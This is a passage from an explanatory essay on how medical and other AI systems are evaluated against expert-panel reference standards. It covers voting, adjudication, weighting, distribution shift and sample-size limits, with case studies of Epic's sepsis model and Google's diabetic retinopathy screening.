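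Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, which takes almost no extra work if the individual votes were kept. This doesn't help with errors that all the experts share, because those cases are counted as unanimous.

### Where experts disagree, and why

Experts can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the question allows more than one reasonable answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives an example of each from notes that an AI system writes for doctors. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has misread it and someone should correct the label. But clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether the note is complete enough, and the tester should keep those answers as they are. Jury theorems need a correct answer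 that exists before anyone votes, and the second kind of question may not have one. If it doesn't, a majority shows which view is more common on the panel.

Who is on the panel can matter a great deal. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, two oncologists independently reviewed 50 of the reference labels. One agreed with all 50 and the other with 34. Fifteen of the 16 disputes were about whether there was enough information to decide or whether a better treatment was available, so the disagreement doesn't look like carelessness.

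In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether an AI's answer met a written criterion. The verdicts come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases, and many of those splits had no majority because the median case had only two graders.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few eccentric doctors would hardly have helped. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity, which testers can't remove, made no measurable difference. This is mildly encouraging, because testers can add missing context. But the effect explained only about 3% of the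 variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

### Other ways to combine opinions

In adjudication, experts discuss a case, so a dissenter can point out a faint line on a scan that the others missed. Researchers have compared this method directly with majority voting on eye images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion helps most when people start with different information or ways of thinking, because they can pool these. A panel whose members have read the same chart and trained at the same hospital has less to pool. Adjudication also relies on the panel accepting the better argument, which isn't certain when one member is the head of department. And if the panel discusses only disputed cases, it never reviews those on which everyone made the same mistake.

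In a common variant, one senior expert settles disagreements. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI system that answers questions from the files of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists answered each of 500 questions separately and agreed on 65.2%. A senior haematologist settled another 28.6%, and the team excluded the remaining 6.2%.

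In one run, the system's answers differed from this reference standard on 115 questions, and the haematologist reviewed them all. The system was right and the reference was wrong on 11, and both answers were defensible on another 39. So even after adjudication, 50 of the 115 apparent failures were not clear failures. The haematologist had also settled the earlier disputes, but a second oncologist rechecked 46 of the 115 questions and mostly agreed with the review. Because the review covered only differences, it couldn't find questions on which the system and the reference agreed on a wrong answer.

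Adjudication can't always resolve a disagreement between experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts rated AI responses after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. On boundaries, one expert still gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The strict rater had a firm view about what an AI must disclaim. Further discussion could produce a single label only if one of them gave up a clinical philosophy, and the label would then reflect which of them gave way. According to the paper, this is one carefully built example that needs replication before anyone generalises from it.

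**Weighting** the experts helps when they differ in skill. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, with independent errors. A simple majority of the three is right 88.9% of the time, which is worse than asking the best one alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that, if errors are independent, the best rule gives each voter a weight that depends on competence. For two equally likely answers, the weight is

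$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The strong expert gets 2.94 and the others 0.85 each, so the strong one outvotes both together.

The tester has to know how accurate each expert is, but doesn't have the right answers to check them against. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating accuracy without those answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority labels, and uses them to estimate how often each expert makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to calculate a new probability for every answer, giving more weight to the experts who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This can correct for a doctor who habitually overdiagnoses.

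But the method assumes that the experts' errors are independent given the true answer. In the shared-error example, it would count the unanimous wrong answers as right and estimate each expert's accuracy at about 90% instead of 80%. A sixth expert who makes the ordinary slips but isn't fooled by the misleading cases would be right 90% of the time, making them the best on the panel. The method would estimate this expert's accuracy at about 80% and give their vote the least weight.

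A tester can also score the system against the full range of expert opinions. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), which proposes measures of this kind, found that experts often differed more from one another than AI models did from the experts' consensus, so a model's score depended heavily on which expert served as the reference. Scoring against the range is fairer when several answers are acceptable, but it assumes that every opinion in the range is reasonable. A system could do well by agreeing with the weakest expert on each case. Adding experts can also make the test easier, because a larger panel will usually give a wider range of opinions.

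An outcome standard, such as a biopsy, does not depend on the experts' shared beliefs. But it assumes that the outcome arrives in time, shows what the right answer was, and exists for every kind of case. Doctors mostly biopsy what looks suspicious, so a test set containing only patients who had a biopsy leaves out the tumours that everyone took for harmless tissue. Those are the shared errors that the tester most needs to find.

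### Five radiology tools at one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied how a major US hospital, which they call Urbanside, tried to check such labels for itself. They spent 11 months of 2019 in its radiology department, where they observed 31 meetings and carried out 22 interviews while 23 managers considered whether to adopt AI tools. The managers were doctors, most of whom still read scans every day or week.

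Five tools had impressive published results, mostly reported as AUCs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one.

| Tool | Developers' reference standard | Reported accuracy | Hospital's reference standard in its pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlining | Outline by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region (a measure of overlap) | One senior neuroradiologist |
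| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Mammogram reading | Biopsy within 120 days | 0.93, or 0.11 above radiologists | One radiologist for most cases, with biopsy or follow-up where available |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis at one year | 0.88, or about 0.05 above experts | As for mammograms |
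| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

At first the managers looked at how many labellers there were, how long they had practised and whether they were specialists. Then they ran the tools on the hospital's own images, and all five disappointed them. One manager called the brain tool's outlines "atrocious" because they took in half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

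The managers found several explanations. The brain tool had been trained on clean research images. Hospitals use different atlases to judge bone age, so the bone-age tool may have learned a different standard from Urbanside's. The ultrasound tool was given only two cropped images, without the patient's history. For the mammogram tool, radiologists had read each image without the patient's earlier ones to keep the comparison with the AI fair, although the profession would regard doing so in practice as malpractice.

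Finally, the managers examined their own labels. When they projected a brain outline their expert had drawn, they found parts they couldn't defend and began arguing about how each would have drawn it. Several standards existed and gave different results. One manager admitted about bone age, "I have no idea how good we are."

Lebovitz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that an expert can state, such as "malignant" or "nine years and four months". Know-how is what the expert does to reach a reliable statement, such as comparing earlier scans, reading the history, ordering another test or phoning a colleague. Radiologists do these things because they know that a single reading is uncertain. A label records only the statement, and the labelling session may have prevented the expert from using this know-how. A tool can therefore match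 the labels closely but still perform worse than radiologists do on the ward.

This explanation is persuasive for the mammogram readers who couldn't see earlier images, but less persuasive for all five failures. The study describes the disappointment mostly in the managers' words, and it can't separate the effects of bad labels from those of unfamiliar images or different local standards. For the two breast tools, the developers had used biopsies while the hospital relied mainly on one radiologist, so a poor result in the pilot could have been the radiologist's fault. A manager said both the mammogram tool and the radiologist had often been wrong.

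The hospital left the future of the two breast tools unclear but moved the other three towards possible use, although their developers had relied on opinion alone. The managers couldn't establish how accurate each tool was, so they considered what harm its mistakes would do instead. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve it. The chest tool would only move urgent patients up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image.

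### When a panel is the best standard available

In the shared-error example, voting still removed almost half of the errors, since each expert was wrong on 20% of cases and the majority on 11%. If the alternative is one tired doctor's opinion, a panel is a large improvement, and waiting for perfect labels before testing a system would leave that doctor's errors in place.

The case for relying on an expert majority is strongest where there is no outcome to check against. No further test will reveal a child's true bone age or settle whether a letter to a patient is clear. One of the mental-health raters said, "There's no blood test for a good response." For some of these questions, the right answer is close to being whatever competent professionals judge it to be, and a panel measures that judgement directly.

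More conditions apply when the majority is deciding a question of fact. The experts should have a record on similar cases whose answers later became known, since otherwise their competence is only assumed. They should have the information they would use at work, including the earlier scans. They should also come from different hospitals and traditions, because a sixth colleague trained in the same department adds little independent judgment. Even a small sample of cases with known outcomes, including some on which the panel was unanimous, would give some idea of how often all the experts are wrong together.

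The defence of majority votes is weak when testers could check the actual outcome but find it slow or expensive to do so. For breast cancer, professional standards call for biopsies or long-term records, and one Urbanside manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result missed a cancer. A panel can deliver its labels in a week, so it is reasonable to start with one, but its speed doesn't justify skipping the later check against outcomes.

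## What past inputs leave out

Even a panel that never made a mistake could label only the cases it was given. Suppose the landlord's three repair managers labeled all 1,000 messages correctly, so the program's true accuracy on them was 97%. The program could still do much worse next year if last year's messages are a poor sample of what tenants will send.

### Four ways a past sample misleads

Some cases are missing from stored records. Tenants with a burst pipe tend to phone, so the landlord's stored messages contain few burst pipes, but a program that later handles phone calls will get many. Researchers also drop some cases on purpose, such as eye photographs too blurred to grade. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis warning program at four American health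 systems. On Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Their definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so they counted patients whose sepsis nobody noticed as not having it, even though an alarm would probably have helped those patients most.

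The mix of inputs can change after a system is tested. In the spring of 2020, American hospitals cancelled routine operations and admitted their first COVID-19 patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the daily share of patients who set off a sepsis model's alert rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker on average.

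The same message from a tenant can need a different answer a year later. If a new law requires a same-day visit for damp in a child's bedroom, every old "can wait" label on such a message becomes wrong. Similarly, the same medical chart may count as sepsis under one definition but not another. Epic now uses an international definition, Sepsis-3, which its spokesperson said did not exist when the company developed its first model (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

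Finally, the harmful cases may be too rare to turn up in a test set. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 children's visits to emergency departments, of which 189, or about one in 880, involved sepsis. A random test set of 1,000 visits would contain about one sepsis case on average, and about a third of such sets would contain none. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. It took the full 166,943 visits to get enough cases to show that Epic's separate model for children caught only 36% of them.

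### Correcting for a changed mix

If only the mix has changed, a tester can correct for it without collecting new labels. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of inputs of kind *x* in the test set and *q*(*x*) their share in deployment. Let ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the system got test case *i* wrong and 0 if it got it right. The tester weights every case by how much commoner its kind has become:

$$\text{estimated deployment error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\ell_i$$

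If 100 of the landlord's 1,000 messages were about heating, and the program got 12 of those and 18 of the other 900 wrong, its error rate was 3%. In a cold winter, heating might account for 40% of messages instead of 10%. To estimate the error rate for that winter, each heating message gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 2/3, which gives (4 × 12 + 2/3 × 18) / 1,000 = 6%. The estimated error rate doubles even though the program is no worse at either kind of message.

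The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 2,000, so the 1,000 messages give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. The correction also assumes that nothing has changed within each kind of message. If this winter's heating messages are harder to judge than last year's, or if the law on damp has changed, the correction relies on error rates that no longer hold.

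The formula doesn't work for heat pumps, because they make up 15% of live messages and none of the test set. The weight would be 0.15 divided by zero, and there are no test messages to apply it to. The landlord can still calculate a range. If the program errs on 3% of the familiar kinds, which make up 85% of live messages, they contribute 2.55 percentage points to the deployment error. Heat-pump messages contribute between 0 and 15 points, so the total is between about 2.6% and 17.6%. The landlord could narrow the range by assuming that heat pumps are much like boilers. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from heating engineers.

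### What sample size can establish

Suppose a system makes no mistakes at all on *n* cases. If its true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent random draws, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *e* at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.

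| Random cases without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So 300 cases without an error are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1%. But *n* should include only cases of the kind that matters. If two of the landlord's 1,000 messages report gas leaks and the program catches both, the upper bound on the share of gas leaks it misses is 78%. To lower that bound to 1%, the program would have to be tested on about 300 reports of gas leaks and miss none.

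The calculation also requires test cases drawn at random from the inputs the system will meet in deployment. A doctor picked MYCIN's ten meningitis cases to be hard and varied. MYCIN missed no treatable organism in them, which gives a bound of 26% in the formula. That isn't a bound on its failure rate among the patients of any actual hospital, whose cases might have been easier. A random sample of last year's records is better than a hand-picked one, but it bounds only last year's error rate. The landlord would get 1% from the formula with 300 live messages, 300 old ones or 300 that a salesman chose, but the 1% would be a limit on the error rate in use only if the messages were live.

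### Many programs pass the same test

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that unless a test covers every possible input, infinitely many programs can pass it and still give a wrong answer on some other input. One such program would store the landlord's 1,000 messages with their labels, look up each new message, and answer "can wait" to any it had not stored. It would score 100% on a test made of those 1,000 messages. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several hypotheses that contradict one another.

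Nobody would knowingly buy the look-up program, and testers keep the labels secret partly to prevent it. But sensible programs from ordinary development can also score the same on 1,000 cases and behave differently on others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

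The ordinary scores would have given a buyer almost no help in choosing the copy that coped best with pixelation. Together, the training data and the test score left the network's treatment of such pictures to chance. The pixelation is artificial, and most buyers would worry more about the drop from 76% to 20%, which affected all the copies, than about the differences between them. But the experiment does answer the reply about sensible programs, because all 50 copies came from the same competent procedure and more ordinary test photographs would have done little to distinguish them.

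### The Epic sepsis model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The data came from three health systems and covered 2013 to 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model recalculates a risk score several times an hour from the patient's electronic record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and each chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, both in its own documents and jointly with other health systems.

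In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They went back over roughly 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results. The AUC was 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold produced the 67% of missed cases mentioned earlier, and only 12% of the alerts were correct, which means about seven false alarms for every real case. (By plain agreement the model was right about 80% of the time. A program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.)

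Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, the most damaging figure, which does not depend on the threshold.

The researchers and Epic both cited the 183 patients who had sepsis, did not get antibiotics in time, and would have set off an alert. The researchers pointed out that these were only 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and Epic that doctors might otherwise have missed them. I think both descriptions are fair, but a hospital also has to consider the work of responding to alerts. The model flagged 18% of all stays, or about 38 stays for each of the 183 patients.

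The score of 0.63 may have been so far below Epic's range because the model was tested on new patients, and there is some evidence for this. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. But Epic and the researchers also used different reference standards. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He and Epic disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, and he thought Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

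University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the scores the model gave 77,000 adults during normal operation at Michigan's hospital. The researchers varied only the cut-off time for predictions and calculated the AUC, which is how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't. The AUC was 87% with predictions from the whole stay, 62% with predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

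Doctors order a blood culture because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion once the order is in the record. The archive in this case contained too much, because a completed chart includes what the staff did after they had begun to work out the diagnosis. A model that detected early sepsis from vital signs and a model that detected doctors' suspicion could get the same score on completed charts, though only the first would be useful at the start of a stay. A large drop can also occur without unfamiliar patients, since the 87% and 53% came from the same hospital.

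In outside validations, AUCs for Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested its first version in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of cases within six hours and gave a median warning of zero minutes. A review of 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covered in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found that the sepsis model's AUC averaged 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models.

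By then Epic had replaced the model. The second version, released in 2022, uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and Epic lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, this time consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. The results still call for caution, because live alerts may have influenced which patients got cultures and antibiotics, and therefore who counted as having sepsis. The AUCs were also lower, at 0.72 to 0.83, when the researchers scored every prediction during a stay separately instead of scoring each patient once.

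The second study also supports part of Epic's original defence, that hospitals have to tune the model. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. Local adjustment has helped other models too. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a program for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUC fell to 0.60 on external data from 87,662 deliveries, then recovered to 0.75 once researchers refitted it to local data. But if a model needs local data before it works, the developer's score on other hospitals' past patients isn't enough to justify switching it on. Epic said that as of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

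### Rankings often survive

The second version beat the first at all four health systems, although the performance of both varied by site. The comparison is imperfect because only the second version had been adjusted to each site. Still, the result fits a common pattern in which scores fall on new data but the ranking of the systems stays the same. That pattern is the best argument for testing on old data.

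The best-known example is the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues made three versions, which differed in how readily people had recognised the labelled object in each picture. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on one version, about 3 points lower on another and about 2 points higher on the third. A detail of how the researchers selected pictures therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points but hardly changed the models' ranking.

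In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) also found that, on a suitable scale, models' accuracy on old data predicted their accuracy on new data almost along a straight line. This held for many models and several kinds of change, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and, more worryingly for medicine, for tissue slides from a hospital the models had not seen.

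Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His research helps explain why benchmarks worked so well. In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a collection as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, with different categories and labels from noisy web captions instead of human annotators. They retrained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

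That result is impressive, but it is about designs, and a hospital or landlord buys one trained system and uses it as it comes. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks often ranked the models differently when they were tested as they came. The rankings agreed much better when the researchers gave every model the same practice material before each test, which customers normally don't do.

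A ranking of two programs survives on new data when both lose about the same number of points, because the loss cancels when you subtract one score from the other. In the inequality for deployment error, both then have the same gap *G*, so they can be compared without knowing its size. The size does matter for approval, where a program has to meet a minimum score. Suppose the landlord requires 95% and tests one program at 97% and another at 94%, and next winter they score 91% and 87%. The landlord picked the better program, but it is still below the minimum.

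Ranking the current staff alongside the models, and defining "good enough" as ranking above the staff, may not solve this, because people and models may not lose the same number of points on new inputs. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested trained people on both the original and the rebuilt test set. The people did equally well on both, while every model did worse on the rebuilt one. A model that narrowly beat the staff on old inputs could therefore fall behind them on new ones without changing its place among the models.

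The second sepsis model has performed better than the first in every comparison at these four health systems. However, at the threshold that catches 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. Whether a ward should accept that many false alarms depends on how long each check takes, what the nurses would otherwise be doing, and how many of the real cases the doctors would have caught anyway.

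## Retinal screening: from a panel's majority to the clinic

Google's program for reading photographs of the eye passed a test on stored images that used the majority vote of experts as the reference standard. Researchers then studied the program in working clinics, so we can compare the test with what happened there.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Screening programmes photograph the back of each eye, and a grader decides from the photographs whether the patient needs to see an eye doctor.

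### The 2016 test

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs and tested it on two other collections: 9,963 images from American screening sites (EyePACS-1) and 1,748 from three French hospitals (Messidor-2). Eight ophthalmologists independently graded the first collection and seven the second. An image counted as referable if at least half of its graders saw moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina (macular edema). A 4 to 4 tie therefore counted as disease, whereas in MYCIN's evaluation the same tie had counted against the program.

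The program gives each image a number between 0 and 1, and its users choose the threshold at which they refer the patient. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for two thresholds. In the table, sensitivity is the share of referable images that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of the other images that it cleared.

| Test set | Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
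| EyePACS-1 | Few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | Few misses | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | Few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | Few misses | 96.1% | 93.9% |

Anyone who went by the agreement score would probably have picked the wrong threshold for screening. On EyePACS-1, the program matched the majority on 97.5% of images at the first threshold and 93.7% at the second. But it missed 66 of the 683 referable images at the first and only about 17 at the second. The second threshold produced about 535 false alarms instead of 150, which seems worth it if a false alarm means an unnecessary appointment and a miss may mean that someone loses their sight.

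The majority label was also least secure on the images that mattered most, the referable ones. On EyePACS-1, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of these, compared with 85.6% of the non-referable images. Gulshan and colleagues warned that the program might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would overlook. They also wanted it tested against experts who had not helped to develop it, since a program can learn its labellers' habits.

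The table covers only "fully gradable" images, the ones that the majority thought clear enough to judge. This rule removed 1,158 images from EyePACS-1, nearly 12% of the total. The team also published an analysis of EyePACS-1 that counted an unreadable image as a reason for referral. At the threshold chosen to miss few cases, sensitivity hardly changed (96.7%), but specificity fell to 84.0%. So the program would have referred 16% of the images that the panel thought clear and free of referable disease, instead of less than 7%.

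*Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), a study of a different program, Pegasus, cautions that Google's results may not be comparable with those from a real clinic, because clinicians had removed the poor-quality images.

### What the majority missed

The Google team then tested the majority vote itself in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). They took 1,958 more EyePACS images, of which 1,813 were gradable. Three retinal specialists graded every image separately and then reached a consensus by adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images. The team retrained the program and then tested it on these images.

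By the adjudicated standard, 210 images showed moderate or worse retinopathy.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Each specialist alone, before discussion | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the specialists, before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Retrained program | 97.1% | 92.3% |

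Voting helped, as expected from the jury theorem, but the specialists' majority still missed disease in 25 of the 210 images. It graded 22 of those 25 as showing no retinopathy at all.

These figures give a value for *M*, the panel's error in the earlier inequality. The ophthalmologists' majority was wrong about referral for retinopathy on 65 of 1,810 images, so *M* was 3.6%. But 34 of those errors were missed cases, which made up 16% of all cases that warranted referral.

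A specialist reviewed the 193 images where the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus grade, and assigned a likely reason to each. The most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, which accounted for 69 images. In another 39, the graders disagreed about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact such as dust on the lens. In 30, they disagreed about whether a mark was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate.

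Missed microaneurysms were the most common mistake, but more than half of them only made the difference between a grade of "none" and "mild", neither of which leads to referral. Mistakes about haemorrhages were more serious. In 11 of the 22 images that the majority had graded two steps too low, the correct grade depended on whether a mark was a haemorrhage.

Dust on a camera lens can cause shared errors. The same speck marks picture after picture, and it can mislead several graders in the same way each time. In 33 of the 39 artifact cases, the ophthalmologists' majority grade was too severe.

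Some of the differences may not have been mistakes, though. During their discussions, the specialists found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, and they agreed on sharper ones. All three said afterwards they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. The consensus is also only the opinion of three people looking at photographs, and Krause and colleagues did not check it against a second panel.

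Changing the reference standard had only a small effect on the 2016 program's score. Its AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.952 against the specialists' majority and 0.942 against their consensus. The change mattered more for development decisions. The program worked on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. When the team raised the resolution and measured the detection of mild or worse disease, the score against the majority improved by only about 1%, probably because the majority had missed the same microaneurysms. The AUC against the consensus rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A developer with only majority labels could easily have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the trouble.

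The retrained program reached an AUC of 0.986 by either standard. Krause and colleagues credit part of the gain to 3,737 adjudicated images, which they used to choose the program's settings. They also trained it on far more images, at higher resolution and with a newer network design, so the adjudication's contribution is hard to isolate.

The retrained program missed 6 of the 210 diseased images and the ophthalmologists' majority missed 34, so the program must have caught at least 28 that the majority did not. If the team had used that majority as its reference standard, it would have counted all 28 as false alarms.

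### Stored photographs from Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. Its national screening programme aims to reach 60% of diabetic patients a year but has reached fewer than half, partly because there aren't enough trained graders.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the retrained program on stored photographs of 7,517 Thai patients. In each of the country's 13 health regions, the study compared the program with a local grader from the screening programme, who was an ophthalmologist in some regions and a nurse or technician in others. On 25,326 gradable images, the program's sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 96.8%, against 73.4% for the graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, 95.6% against 98.0%.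 The country, the patients and many of the cameras were new to the program, so this was a fair test of whether its accuracy would carry over.

The reference standard, however, made both the program and the grader look more accurate than they were. To save time, the specialists adjudicated only the images on which the two disagreed about referable disease, plus a random 5% of those on which they agreed. For the rest, their shared answer counted as correct. In the random sample, the specialists rejected about 4% of the shared answers.

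The group was very large, so a rate of 4% meant many images. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues extended that rate to all the images nobody had checked, the program's sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%. The program still led by more than 20 points, but a health ministry that required 90% sensitivity would have approved it at 96.8% and rejected it at 86.2%.

The team also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the program or the grader had rated them unreadable, and acknowledged that this might have inflated the results. The program assessed image quality fairly well. When specialists reviewed a sample of images whose readability was in dispute, they agreed with the program's rating 71% of the time.

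### Eleven clinics

From late 2018, Thai clinics used the program on patients as they came in. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the program needed higher-quality images than the clinics could easily provide.

MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that nurses in the study were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had built it to reject blurred images because guessing from them could be dangerous.

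Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the eye was healthy, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. The program also ran on remote computers, so the clinic had to upload every image over its internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

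When the program rejects images, the clinic can end up with more referrals and more undetected disease. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have referable disease, roughly the rate in EyePACS-1. If the program reads every image with the 2016 sensitivity of 97.5% and specificity of 93.4%, the clinic refers 78 patients with the disease and 61 without it, or 139 in all. Now suppose the program rejects the images of 200 patients at random and the clinic refers all 200. It also refers 62 patients with the disease and 49 without it from the other 800, so the total rises to 311. About 16 of the 200 have referable disease. If half of the 200 never make the trip, about 8 of those cases go undetected, compared with about 2 missed through the program's reading errors.

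An unreadable image was not a new problem in 2018, as the earlier studies show.

| Images | Who judged readability | Share not fully readable |
|---|---|---|
| Development images checked for quality (2016) | Ophthalmologists | 24.9% |
| EyePACS-1 (2016) | Majority of eight ophthalmologists | 11.6% |
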